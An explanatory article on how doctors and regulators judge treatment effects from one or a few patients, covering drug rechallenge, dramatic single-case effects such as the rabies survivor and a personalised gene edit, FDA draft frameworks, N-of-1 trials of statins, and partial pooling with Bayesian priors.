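To test whether a drug makes a patient's skin sensitive to light, doctors put the drug on some patches of skin and a drug-free preparation on others, then shine ultraviolet light on some of each. If the skin reacts only where it received both the drug and the light, neither alone explains the reaction. This is a controlled experiment on one person. The test can miss a real sensitivity, and without the comparison patches, doctors could mistake irritation from the drug itself for sensitivity to light.

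Showing that a product caused an infection also requires a laboratory test. Doctors treat bladder cancer with BCG, which contains live bacteria, but patients with cancer catch infections in many other ways, so the bacteria in the patient have to match those in the product.

Aronson and Hauben acknowledge that researchers still need other studies to measure the risk. One triamterene stone proves that the drug can cause stones, but the risk could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and a doctor choosing between blood pressure drugs needs to know which. Measuring the risk requires also counting the people who took the drug and had no stone.

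Cures seldom leave physical evidence of what caused them. A patient whose pneumonia clears up on an antibiotic looks much like one who would have recovered anyway. A doctor who wants to credit a treatment after one or two cases therefore usually has to rely on the timing and size of the improvement.

### Stopping and restarting a drug

Doctors also use timing to investigate side effects. If a rash appears soon after a patient starts a drug, her doctor may stop the drug to see whether the rash fades, and sometimes restart it to see whether the rash returns. Specialists call stopping the drug "dechallenge" and restarting it "rechallenge".

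Suppose this patient has a 10% chance of getting a rash in any week without the drug, and a 90% chance in her first week on it if she is sensitive to it. A rash in the first week has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the probability that she is sensitive from 5% to 32%. If the rash clears up and then returns in the first week after she restarts the drug, the combined ratio is 81, and the probability rises to 81%.

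The return of the rash is better evidence than its first appearance, even though the calculation gives them the same weight. The doctor suspected the drug because of the first rash, which may have been one of many possible coincidences. When she restarts the drug, she already knows which drug and symptom she is testing. The fading of the rash in between adds less evidence, because most rashes fade anyway.

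A patient who expects a symptom to return may be more likely to feel it. Aronson and Hauben therefore consider restarting a drug more convincing as evidence if the patient doesn't know about it, and cite a report of acute back pain during infusions of the heart drug amiodarone. Comparing the drug with a placebo strengthens the evidence further.

Restarting a drug that may have caused liver failure would be unethical, and restarting one suspected of causing a birth defect would be pointless. Even if the reaction doesn't return when the drug is restarted, the drug may still have caused it the first time. Amoxicillin, for example, often causes a rash in people who have glandular fever but can take the drug later without trouble.

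### Effects too large to need a trial

Some treatments work so quickly that nobody needs to stop and restart them to see that they work. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) describe a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blows into the child's mouth with the clear nostril closed. The bead came out easily.

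Glasziou and colleagues compare how fast a problem resolves with and without treatment. Suppose the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds, and came out within ten seconds of the kiss. That is one success in one period with the treatment and none in 720 periods without it. They replace the zero with a half to avoid dividing by zero:

rate ratio = (1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

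If the bead was going to come out at a random moment anyway, the chance that it would come out during the kiss is about 1 in 720. Glasziou and colleagues suggest that an effect is very likely to be real if the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of getting the result by chance is below 1%.

Both numbers depend on how long the bead had been stuck. If the mother had tried the kiss after ten minutes, the ratio would have been 120, but the chance of a coincidence would have been 1 in 60, which is too high to satisfy the rule.

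Another of their examples is a port-wine stain (a birthmark) that has stayed the same for ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment. They calculate a rate ratio of 80 and call the evidence "relatively convincing". But ten years contain only 40 periods of three months, so by the reasoning they used for the bead, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A single patient doesn't quite satisfy their rule, though two patients with the same history would. To remove any doubt that the stain had changed, they suggest photographing it every three months and asking people who don't know the date of the treatment to pick the best picture.

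They set the threshold at 10 because of confounding, which occurs when treated and untreated patients differ in some other way that affects the outcome. Suppose a trait makes recovery 20 times as likely, and 90% of treated patients but only 5% of untreated patients have it. Even if the treatment is useless, treated patients will recover about 9.3 times as often, since (1 + 0.9 × 19) ÷ (1 + 0.05 × 19) ≈ 9.3. Differences that extreme are rare, so a ratio above 10 is hard to explain by confounding. Studies without randomisation did mislead doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, but the relative risks in those studies were only about 2.

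The rule is easiest to apply when an illness is stable or steadily gets worse, because doctors can then predict what would happen without treatment. Asthma, migraine and depression vary from month to month, so one good month after a new treatment is weak evidence that it works. For these conditions, Glasziou and colleagues usually want a randomised trial.

An effect can also be real in one patient but not appear in others. Glasziou and colleagues warn that a single success probably overstates how well a treatment works, because people tend to report successes. They recommended the mother's kiss only after finding a series of 19 children in which it had worked for 15.

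### A girl who survived rabies

In September 2004 a bat bit Jeanna Giese, a 15-year-old in Wisconsin. She did not get the rabies vaccine, which nearly always prevents the disease if given soon after a bite, and she fell ill about a month later. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear. The few well-documented survivors before her had all received some vaccine before they became ill.

Rodney Willoughby and his colleagues put Giese into a coma with sedatives and the anaesthetic ketamine, and gave her two antiviral drugs. They thought rabies killed mainly by disrupting the brain's activity, so a sedated brain might survive until the immune system cleared the virus. She left hospital after 76 days and had to relearn how to walk and talk, but she later graduated from college.

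Her survival easily satisfies the two numerical conditions of Glasziou and colleagues' rule. If 1 patient in 1,000 survives without the treatment, the ratio of survival rates is 1,000, and the probability that she would have survived without it is 0.1%. As in the earlier calculation for rabies, a 5% prior probability that the treatment works would rise to 97% if a working treatment saved 60% of patients.

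Doctors then tried versions of the treatment, which became known as the Milwaukee protocol, on other patients, most of whom died. By 2013 the neurologist Alan Jackson had counted more than 20 failures. Willoughby and other supporters credit the protocol with several more survivors, but critics argue that some of these patients had received vaccine before they fell ill and that others may have had a mild infection. In 2016 Jackson and Frederick Zeiler reviewed the evidence and recommended that doctors abandon the protocol.

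The 97% was too high because it was based on the survival rate for rabies patients in general. Giese already had antibodies against the virus when she reached hospital, and her doctors never found the virus in her samples. She may have been fighting off the infection unusually well before anyone treated her. If 1 in 20 patients like her would survive with ordinary intensive care, the likelihood ratio falls from 600 to 12, and the probability that the protocol works falls to 39%. A teenager in Texas who appeared to have rabies recovered in 2009 without intensive care. Her diagnosis is less certain because it depended on antibodies, but her recovery suggests that some people can survive without the protocol.

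The later deaths are strong evidence against a large benefit. If the protocol saved 60% of patients, the chance that 20 patients would all die would be 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million. If it saved 10%, the chance would be 12%, so these deaths don't exclude a small benefit. But experiments on infected mice and nerve cells did not support the theory behind using ketamine.

Giese's survival required an unusual explanation, but the treatment was only one of several unusual things about her case. She also recovered over weeks, while receiving several drugs and constant care, so even if treatment saved her, the case can't show that the coma was responsible. There was no similar doubt about the bead, which had been stuck until the kiss and came out within seconds.

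### A gene-editing treatment for one child

KJ Muldoon, born in August 2024, has a severe deficiency of an enzyme called CPS1. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and the liver needs CPS1 to turn that ammonia into urea. Without the enzyme, ammonia builds up and damages the brain. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. The others need drugs that remove nitrogen and a very low-protein diet, usually until they can have a liver transplant.

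KJ had inherited a faulty copy of the CPS1 gene from each parent. In one copy, a single wrong DNA letter made his cells stop building the enzyme partway through. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and their colleagues in Philadelphia spent about six months making a treatment for that error. The treatment uses tiny fatty particles to carry two kinds of RNA into liver cells. The cells use one kind to make a protein that can change a single DNA letter, and the other guides this protein to the error. Correcting one copy of the gene in enough cells should help, since people with one working copy are usually healthy.

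Doctors gave KJ a low dose in February 2025, when he was almost seven months old, a dose three times as large about three weeks later, and a third dose in April. In the seven weeks after the first dose, they were able to increase the protein in his diet and halve his dose of the drug that removes nitrogen. He also came through viral infections during this time, which can cause a dangerous rise in ammonia in children with his disease. The researchers reported no serious side effects.

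KJ's survival is weak evidence that the treatment worked. If half of babies with the disease survive without the treatment, survival can be at most twice as likely with it, and KJ had already lived through the most dangerous months. The changes in his diet and medicine are better evidence, because a child with this disease wouldn't normally start to need less medicine while eating more protein.

But the doctors who made these changes knew that he had received the treatment. They may have been more willing to give him protein afterwards, and he might have tolerated some of the increase earlier. A baby's need for protein also changes with growth. Hopeful doctors could raise his protein or cut his medicine only so far before blood tests showed a rise in ammonia, but those tests don't show exactly what he would have tolerated without the treatment.

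The doctors also had good reason to expect the treatment to work. The editor had corrected KJ's mutation in cells and in mice. KJ's disease has one known cause and the treatment was designed to correct it, so Stegenga's argument for low priors doesn't apply. Suppose the changes in his diet and medicine have a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability that the treatment helped him would then be 34% with a prior of 5%, and 91% with a prior of 50%.

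A theory about how a treatment works doesn't justify a high prior by itself. Willoughby had a theory about how the coma would work. KJ's doctors had tested more of the steps in theirs, but they didn't biopsy his liver because they considered it too risky, so nobody knows how many of his liver cells have the corrected gene.

The case also can't show how long the benefit will last, or whether the editor made harmful changes elsewhere in his DNA that could cause illness years later. The lack of serious side effects in one child is weak evidence that the treatment is safe, because even if it seriously harmed half of the children treated, one child would have an even chance of escaping harm.

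KJ went home in June 2025 after 307 days in hospital. His family and doctors have since said that he is growing and developing well. His doctors have not called him cured, and he will need monitoring for many years.

Almost nobody else could use KJ's treatment, because it targets his particular mutation. Other children might benefit from the same particles and editing protein with a different guide. His case is therefore more useful for predicting how similar treatments will perform than how other patients would respond to his. But each new guide could miss its target or alter the wrong part of the DNA, so one success is only limited evidence that the next treatment of this kind will work.

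### What US regulators propose to accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants controlled trials before it approves a drug, which is impossible if only one or two people could take it. In November 2025 the agency's leaders proposed another route in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with KJ's treatment as an example. The FDA followed this in February 2026 with a draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). The framework has five elements:

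- The developer identifies a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality that is clearly connected to the disease.
- The treatment targets that abnormality or something close to it in the chain of causes.
- Researchers know the natural history of the disease in untreated patients well.
- The developer confirms that the treatment reached or edited its target.
- Patients' symptoms improve, or the disease takes a better course.

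To approve a treatment, the FDA still legally requires "substantial evidence" that it works, but expects that one well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence could provide it. The study may include very few patients and may compare them with the natural history of the disease instead of a placebo group. Developers must explain why a randomised trial isn't feasible, and choose the outcomes and method of analysis in advance.

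In some situations, the FDA would accept a comparison between a patient's condition after treatment and an estimate of what would have happened without it. The effect must be "dramatic or self-evident", follow the treatment quickly, and be unlikely to have happened spontaneously. The estimate may come from natural history data, general knowledge of the disease, or observation of the patient before treatment. A patient's own baseline can serve as the control only if there is good reason to think it would have continued without treatment.

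The FDA takes this rule from guidance it published in 2001. It is close to Glasziou and colleagues' approach, except that the FDA doesn't say how large an effect has to be to count as dramatic. A numerical threshold would make the rule more predictable, but a rate ratio would be hard to calculate when doctors adjust several things at once, as in KJ's case.

The FDA recommends observing patients before treatment, ideally from the time researchers identify them. This gives a more reliable baseline than a single measurement, which might be taken on a bad day. When a disease progresses slowly, any benefit is hard to see, and the FDA says "robust" natural history data will probably be necessary. For diseases that fluctuate, it will consider longer follow-up or laboratory measures of benefit.

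KJ's case has most of these elements. He had a known mutation, and the editor targeted it. Nobody confirmed the edit in his liver, but the FDA would accept laboratory evidence as confirmation that a treatment reaches its target. The agency also considers some measurement of the treatment's direct biological effect in patients "likely essential". It is less clear whether seven weeks of changes in his diet and medicine count as a dramatic effect.

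The most far-reaching part of the draft covers patients whose mutations nobody has treated before. A company could test an editor in patients with several mutations in the same gene, get approval, and later add versions for other mutations. For each new version, it would have to show in the laboratory that the editor works at the intended site and check for edits elsewhere, but it might not need to treat a patient with that mutation first.

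This is a reasonable way to generalise if the versions differ only in their guides, but a few successes would leave much uncertainty. Suppose a company treats five patients, each with a different version, and all five improve because of the treatment. Even if the true success rate across versions were only 55%, this would happen about 5% of the time. Much of the evidence for the next patient therefore has to come from the laboratory tests.

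In October 2026 the FDA published a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, on how to apply for approval of these products and manage them afterwards. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes it as a framework for approving therapies that benefit different subsets of patients with the same disease. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*, it also covers products that a company develops in several versions under a single application to begin human testing.

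Neither guidance appears to be final. The FDA still listed the February document as a draft in June 2026, after comments closed on 27 April. Comments on the October draft closed on 27 November. The recommendations in both drafts don't bind the agency or drug companies.

### Which diseases should qualify

The lawyer Holly Fernandez Lynch and the physician Steven Joffe support the framework for treatments that only one or a few patients can use. In a comment to the FDA, which appears in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they object to officials' suggestions that it be used more widely. In its February draft, the agency tells developers to show that a mutation is unique to the patient or patients they treat. But it had written in a November 2025 article that the pathway would also be available for common diseases with unmet need, and a senior FDA official later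 said the agency would not limit it to "ultra-rare diseases". Fernandez Lynch and Joffe worry that wider use could inappropriately lower the standard for approval.

RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program* reports that the drug industry trade groups PhRMA and BIO asked the FDA to extend the plausible mechanism framework beyond rare diseases. PhRMA suggested including some chronic diseases for which the scientific rationale is strong, the risks are low, and patients might benefit meaningfully.

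Fernandez Lynch and Joffe have the better argument about most common diseases. Companies can run trials for these diseases, and many of the treatments have modest effects that are hard to see in a few patients, even when the scientific rationale is good.

Rarity is a reason for doing without a trial, but it doesn't make a single case more convincing. A rare disease that comes and goes is as hard to study in one patient as migraine is. One patient can provide strong evidence about a common condition, however, if it is stable and the treatment works at once. The FDA should therefore consider how predictable a disease is separately from how many people have it.

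Several groups object to the requirement for a well-characterised natural history, because little is known about many rare diseases. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that patient groups told the FDA the requirement is vague and could exclude many of the treatments the framework is for. Friends of Cancer Research (2026), a US advocacy organisation, asked the agency to define "well-characterised natural history" and list the minimum data a developer would need.

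One recovery after treatment is more convincing when researchers have records of many untreated patients who did not improve. Suppose they have ten such records. The true rate of spontaneous improvement could still be as high as 26%, since ten patients in a row would fail to improve about 5% of the time at that rate. With 100 such records, the limit falls to 3%. If a treatment would help every patient, one improvement has a likelihood ratio of about 4 if the spontaneous rate is 26%, and about 33 if it is 3%. Ten records may therefore be too few to make one recovery convincing, even if they are complete.

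Observing the patient before treatment can make up for some of the missing records. ISPE (2026), a society for researchers who study medicines in populations, says the draft leaves it unclear whether such within-person data are acceptable. The FDA allows them for rapid, dramatic effects, but developers would need to know how much they count when the effect is slower. If a child has lost a little strength every month for two years and then starts to regain it after treatment, that is good evidence that the treatment worked, even without records of other patients. But if the disease sometimes pauses or improves by itself, the child's record may be too short to show this.

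The Muscular Dystrophy Association points out that when only one person has a disease, a trial may treat everyone who has it. The average treatment effect in that population is then the patient's individual effect, and doctors don't need to apply the result to anyone else. But no one is left to buy the treatment, so a company has little reason to seek approval. The association therefore argues that such patients need alternatives to a system that depends on sales.

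## Trials in one person and the weight of a patient's own data

When a treatment has a large and sudden effect, doctors can see it in one patient without a formal trial. Most effects are smaller, and many chronic conditions change from week to week, but a doctor can still measure such an effect in one patient by repeating the comparison. In an N-of-1 trial, the patient alternates several times between two treatments, or between a treatment and a placebo, ideally blinded and in random order.

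### How an N-of-1 trial works

Suppose a woman with arthritis wants to know whether a painkiller helps her. A pharmacist gives her three pairs of numbered bottles, each bottle holding enough tablets for two weeks. In each pair, one bottle contains the drug and the other an identical-looking placebo, and the pharmacist tosses a coin to decide which comes first. The woman scores her pain every day, and neither she nor her doctor knows which bottle is which until the end. Each pair, or cycle, gives one difference in pain scores between drug and placebo, and the mean of the three differences estimates how much the drug helps her.

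The coin tosses protect against trends. If her pain is falling by one point every two weeks, and she always takes the placebo first, a useless drug will look one point better than the placebo. With a random order, the trend is as likely to favor the placebo as the drug. Random order also makes it easy to calculate how likely a result is by chance. If the drug does nothing, she has a 1 in 8 chance of feeling better on it in all three cycles. With five cycles, the chance falls to 1 in 32.

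Effects that outlast a treatment period cause a different error. Suppose the drug lowers her pain by 4 points, and half of this effect lasts through the next two weeks. A placebo period that follows a drug period will then show a 2-point drop, so the drug will seem only 2 points better than the placebo. To avoid this, researchers leave a gap without treatment, called a washout, or ignore the scores from the first part of each period.

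Psychologists had long run repeated experiments on single subjects when Gordon Guyatt, David Sackett and their colleagues brought the randomised version, the N-of-1 trial, to medicine in *Determining optimal therapy*, a 1986 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their patient was a man with poorly controlled asthma, and the trial suggested that theophylline, which he was taking to help him breathe, was making him worse. Guyatt later coined the term "evidence-based medicine". In 2000 he and other members of that movement ranked N-of-1 trials above all other evidence for deciding how to treat an individual, even though the movement puts case reports, which also describe single patients, at or near the bottom.

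### Which conditions and treatments it suits

Nobody can observe a patient with and without a treatment at once, so an N-of-1 trial compares the same patient in different periods. The condition's underlying severity therefore has to stay roughly the same on average throughout the trial. It can vary from day to day, so doctors can study migraine or asthma this way. Pneumonia is unsuitable because the patient will have recovered or died before the second period.

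The treatment's effect also has to wear off. Nobody can undo an operation or a gene edit to see whether the symptoms return. Slow-acting treatments can be tested in principle, but the trial takes a long time. If an antidepressant needs six weeks to work and two weeks to wear off, three cycles of two eight-week periods each will last 48 weeks.

An N-of-1 trial requires an outcome that can happen repeatedly. A patient can use one to find out whether a statin makes her muscles ache, but not whether it will prevent a heart attack. Senn recommends these trials for chronic or recurring conditions, and mentions trials of fentanyl for cancer pain and temazepam for poor sleep. For drugs that patients take once or rarely for a degenerative or fatal disease, he suggests careful modelling of repeated measurements instead.

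### Combining the patient's results with the average

Suppose earlier research has found that the painkiller lowers pain by 5 points on average on a 100-point scale. In her first cycle, the woman with arthritis has 15 points less pain on the drug than on the placebo. She might expect a benefit of 15 points in future, because that is what happened to her, or 5 points, because one cycle could easily be a fluke. The best estimate is usually somewhere between the two. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage:

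estimate = w × own mean + (1 − w) × population mean

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/k)

- The own mean is the patient's average benefit over the cycles she has completed.
- The population mean is the average benefit across patients.
- τ (tau) is the standard deviation of patients' true benefits, so it measures the variation in treatment effects.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the result of a single cycle around the patient's own true benefit.
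- k is the number of cycles.
- w is the weight on the patient's own data, between 0 and 1.

The formula for w minimizes the average squared error of the estimate. The patient's own mean differs from her true benefit by chance, with an average squared error of σ²/k. The population mean has an average squared error of τ², because patients' true benefits vary around it. The two errors are unrelated, so a mixture of the two means has an average squared error of w²σ²/k + (1 − w)²τ². This is smallest when wσ²/k = (1 − w)τ², and solving for w gives the formula. If patients' true benefits and the chance errors both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the same estimate, with the population figures as the prior.

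If τ is 3, σ is 6 and the woman's own mean stays at 15, the results are:

| Cycles | Weight on own data | Estimated benefit | Squared error using only the average | Squared error using only own data | Squared error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 7 | 9 | 36 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 12.5 | 9 | 3 | 2.25 |

After one cycle, the average for other people is a better guide for her than her own result. Senn makes this point about pain scores and cholesterol levels, for which the average of all participants can predict a person's result better than that person's own data "taken just once". The patient in this example needs four cycles before her own data are as accurate as the average. Guyatt's ranking is therefore right only when the trial is long enough or patients differ enough.

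If the drug has the same effect on everyone, τ is 0 and so is w. Any departure from 5 in her results must then be luck, so the estimate should stay at 5 however many cycles she completes. But an average of 15 over twelve cycles would be almost impossible by luck alone, so it would be a good reason to doubt that τ is 0. For many drugs, researchers don't know how much the effect varies between patients, so they can't be sure how much weight to give a patient's own data.

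### Statins and the expectation of side effects

Many people stop taking statins because of muscle pain and other symptoms, but placebo-controlled trials have found little difference in symptoms between statins and placebo. A patient whose legs ached on a statin may not find those trials reassuring, because they tested other people. Two British teams therefore ran N-of-1 trials in people who had reported such symptoms.

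The first team published initial results of its trial, SAMSON (Self-Assessment Method for Statin Side-effects Or Nocebo), in 2020. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) gave the full results. SAMSON's participants had all stopped taking statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting them. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reported the second trial, StatinWISE, whose participants had stopped taking statins or were thinking of stopping because of muscle symptoms. Both trials used 20 mg of atorvastatin a day.

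| | SAMSON | StatinWISE |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 60 | 200 |
| Periods | 12 of one month: 4 statin, 4 placebo, 4 without tablets | 6 of two months: 3 statin, 3 placebo |
| Symptom scale | 0 to 100, every day | 0 to 10, last seven days of each period |
| Average score on the statin | 16.3 | 1.68 |
| Average score on the placebo | 15.4 | 1.85 |
| Average score without tablets | 8.0 | not tested |
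| People who completed the trial | 49 | 114 |

The participants in SAMSON felt worse in the months when they took statins than in the months when they took no tablets, but they felt almost as bad when they took the placebo. Howard and colleagues divided the extra symptoms on the placebo by the extra symptoms on the statin and got 0.90. They concluded that 90% of the symptoms came from taking a tablet rather than from the drug in it. This is called the nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. Without the months with no tablets, the researchers couldn't have distinguished this effect from aches the participants would have had anyway.

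The statin may still have caused some symptoms. The p-value of 0.39 implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.1 to 2.9 for the 0.9-point difference between statin and placebo. At the top of that range, the drug would account for about a third of the extra symptoms.

Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each person, but the individual data were too noisy. The ratio divides the increase in symptoms on the placebo by the increase on the statin, and some participants had almost the same symptoms on the statin as without tablets, so the divisor was close to zero. Someone who scored 10 without tablets, 10.5 on the statin and 13 on the placebo would have a ratio of 3 ÷ 0.5, or 6. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a 95% interval from −62 to 67. A statistician advised the team to combine everyone's scores before calculating the ratio. Four months on each treatment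 therefore provided enough data to estimate the ratio for the group, but not for every participant.

SAMSON also casts doubt on stopping and restarting a drug as a test for symptoms that only the patient can feel. Within three days of stopping their tablets, participants' symptom scores fell by more than half on 50% of occasions with the statin and 60% with the placebo, so quick relief gives a doctor almost no help in deciding whether the drug was to blame. Patients who experiment by themselves also tend to stop when they feel worst and restart when they feel well, so their symptoms are likely to improve after stopping and get worse after restarting, whatever the tablet contains. A fixed schedule prevents this timing problem, but only a placebo can show whether the same relief would follow stopping a tablet without the drug.

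StatinWISE had a similar result for muscle symptoms. Among the 151 people with usable data, scores were 0.11 points lower on the statin than on the placebo, with a 95% interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher. An average increase of even a quarter of a point is therefore unlikely in people like them. But 86 of the 200 participants didn't finish, and 18 withdrew because of intolerable muscle symptoms while on the statin, compared with 13 on the placebo. If a few people are sensitive to statins, they may be among those who left. One participant in SAMSON withdrew after having extreme symptoms as soon as the second and third statin months began, although not in the first.

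The StatinWISE team gave participants their own results at the end of the trial. Of the 113 who received them, 17 had scored at least one point worse on the statin, and the team told these 17 that statins might be contributing to their symptoms. Some or all of these 17 results may be due to chance. If people's average differences follow a bell curve centred on −0.11, and 15% of them are above 1, their standard deviation is about 1.1. Ordinary changes in muscle pain from one period to the next alone would produce this spread if they had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

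With partial pooling, these participants would have received a more cautious message. Suppose the statin's true effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the rest of the spread is chance. The weight on a person's own data is then 0.5² ÷ 1.1², or about 0.2. Someone who scored 1.5 points worse on the statin would have an estimated true effect of about 0.2 points.

### Whether these trials improve treatment

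Six months after SAMSON, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again. In StatinWISE, 74 of the 113 people who received their results had restarted or planned to. Neither trial had a comparison group of similar patients who didn't take part, so we can't tell how many would have restarted after, for example, a long talk with a doctor. The individual results may not have influenced these decisions much. In StatinWISE, 68% of those who heard that statins were probably not causing their symptoms planned to restart, but so did 53% of those who heard that statins might be.

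In the PREEMPT trial, published in 2018, Richard Kravitz, who had warned in 2004 about what averages can conceal, and his colleagues randomly assigned 215 patients with chronic muscle or joint pain to usual care or to an N-of-1 trial. Each patient in the N-of-1 group chose two treatments to compare with a clinician's help and recorded the results on a phone app. After 26 weeks, pain interfered with daily life slightly less in the N-of-1 group. The difference was 1.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 in the general population, and the 95% interval ran from 2.9 points better to 0.2 points worse. The N-of-1 patients reported more involvement in decisions about their medicines.

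Most of the interval in PREEMPT favours N-of-1 trials, so the study didn't show that they are useless for pain. But there is a general reason to expect a small benefit. Suppose two treatments work equally well on average, and the difference between them varies across patients with a standard deviation of τ. If each patient chooses a treatment using the partially pooled estimate, the average gain over giving everyone the same treatment is about 0.4 × τ × √w. If τ is 3 and w is 0.5, the gain is 0.85 points. Even with unlimited data (w = 1), it would be only 1.2 points.

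The gain can be smaller still when one option is clearly better on average. In the arthritis example, the drug lowers pain by 5 points on average and τ is 3, so it makes pain worse in only about 5% of patients. Four cycles would rarely give a patient good reason to refuse it. An N-of-1 trial is more worthwhile if the drug has side effects or costs that a 5-point benefit barely justifies, because the patient's own results can then easily change the decision.

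### Where the prior comes from

To use partial pooling, a doctor needs the population mean, τ and σ. An ordinary trial, in which each patient gets one treatment, can supply the mean but not τ.

A series of N-of-1 trials can supply all three. The spread of results across cycles in the same patient shows how large σ is. With k cycles per patient, the variance of the patients' means is τ² + σ²/k, so subtracting σ²/k, the part due to chance, leaves τ². Suppose many patients complete four cycles each, σ is 6, and the variance of their means is 18. Chance accounts for 36/4, or 9, which leaves 9 for τ², so τ is 3.

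A short series of patients gives only a rough estimate of τ. If the variance of 18 came from just 20 patients, τ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.4, even if σ were known exactly. For the woman who averages 15 points over four cycles, the estimated benefit could then be anywhere from 6.4 to 12.7. A doctor who reported only the figure of 10 would hide most of this uncertainty.

The people in the series should also resemble the patient. Someone whose muscles ache on a statin is better compared with the participants in SAMSON and StatinWISE than with all statin users, because those participants had also reported symptoms. This is the reference class problem again, but here a long enough N-of-1 trial can gradually correct a poor choice of group.

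### Patients pulled too far toward the average

Partial pooling reduces the average error across patients, but it can increase the error for unusual ones. With four cycles in the arthritis example, it gives a smaller expected squared error than the patient's own data for anyone whose true benefit is between about −0.2 and 10.2 points. If benefits follow a bell curve, about 92% of patients fall in this range. The other 8% would do better to rely on their own results, but they can't know beforehand that they are in this group.

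The problem is worse when the unusual patients form a distinct group. Suppose the painkiller lowers pain by 4 points in 90% of patients and by 14 points in the other 10%, who have a rare gene. The mean and τ are still 5 and 3, so the formula gives the same estimate of 10 for a woman who averages 15 over four cycles. But no patient has a true benefit of 10. Her results are almost 800 times as probable if she has the rare gene as if she doesn't. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the probability that she has it is about 99%, and her expected benefit is 13.9.

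The error comes from assuming a bell curve, not from combining her data with population figures. If a test for the gene existed, her doctor could also compare her with other carriers from the start.

According to Herrett and colleagues, statins cause muscle disease in about 1 in 10,000 people treated each year, and a small share of these cases progress to severe muscle breakdown. StatinWISE excluded people with very high levels of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. The estimate for a patient with such a level shouldn't be pulled toward the trial's average of almost no effect, because the trial included no such patients. Giving such a patient more statins just to collect data would also be dangerous.

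### What US regulators ask of a prior

Drug companies face the same problem when they use old data to help interpret a new trial. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, published in January 2026, covers when they may do this and how they should justify it. The agency doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December.

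The guidance is about trials of groups, but it includes the same form of partial pooling, applied to subgroups instead of individual patients. The estimated effect in each subgroup is a weighted average of its own result and the overall result. In a large trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, for example, analysts used this method to estimate effects in Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world.

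Companies may also borrow data from earlier trials. A phase 3 trial of Rebyota, a treatment made from gut microbes to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections, formally included data from a phase 2 trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes the conditions for using Bayesian methods. A company has to choose its prior before the trial, review all the relevant evidence, including evidence that the drug may not work, and explain how it avoided selecting the most favourable studies. It also has to show that the earlier patients, treatments and outcomes were similar enough to those in the new trial. Doctors who form a prior from the patients they remember best do not meet most of these conditions.

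Partial pooling assumes that the subgroups are "exchangeable", meaning that before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect a larger effect in one subgroup than in another. The FDA gives the example of a cancer drug that targets a particular molecule, where the assumption fails because patients whose tumours have the molecule should benefit more. In such cases, the FDA suggests putting the known difference into the model first and pooling only what remains unexplained. The same approach would help carriers of the rare painkiller gene.

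The FDA also expects companies to give borrowed data less weight when their relevance is uncertain. Suppose a drug lowers a symptom score by 5 points in a trial of 1,000 adults and has no effect in a trial of 50 children. If each adult counts as much as each child, the combined estimate is 4.8 points. If each adult counts one-twentieth as much as a child, the estimate is 2.5 points. The result therefore depends largely on a judgment about how similar adults and children are.

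A fixed discount stays the same even if the new results clearly conflict with the old ones. The guidance also describes methods that borrow less when this happens. One of them mixes two priors, such as a narrow one based on earlier data and a wide one that allows for a patient or group quite unlike those studied before. For the woman with arthritis, a doctor might give 90% of the weight to the original prior and 10% to one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 10:

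| Cycles averaging 15 points | Estimate with the original prior | Estimate with the mixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 11.3 |
| 12 | 12.5 | 13.8 |

One surprising cycle hardly changes the estimate, but a long run of them raises the model's probability that she is not a typical patient. The results depend on the 10%, which the doctor still has to choose.

The FDA therefore asks companies to measure how much the prior influences the result and to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. One measure is the "effective sample size", the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior. In an N-of-1 trial, the equivalent is a number of cycles, σ²/τ². For the original painkiller prior this is 36/9, so the prior counts as much as four cycles of the patient's own data.

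Borrowing usually makes a trial more likely to favour an ineffective drug, but the FDA advises against using this increase to measure how much a prior borrows. The agency considers it inconsistent to judge a prior that expects a benefit by assuming there is none. But the prior may be wrong, and patients would want to know what happens then. The FDA addresses this by also asking companies to simulate trials in which the drug doesn't work in the new population.

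*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics, in its comments on the draft guidance, wanted the FDA to say that children are not a single group. Adult data may be a good guide to a drug's effect in a 15-year-old but a poor guide to its effect in a toddler, so discounting adult data equally for all children would pull estimates for the youngest too far toward the adult average.

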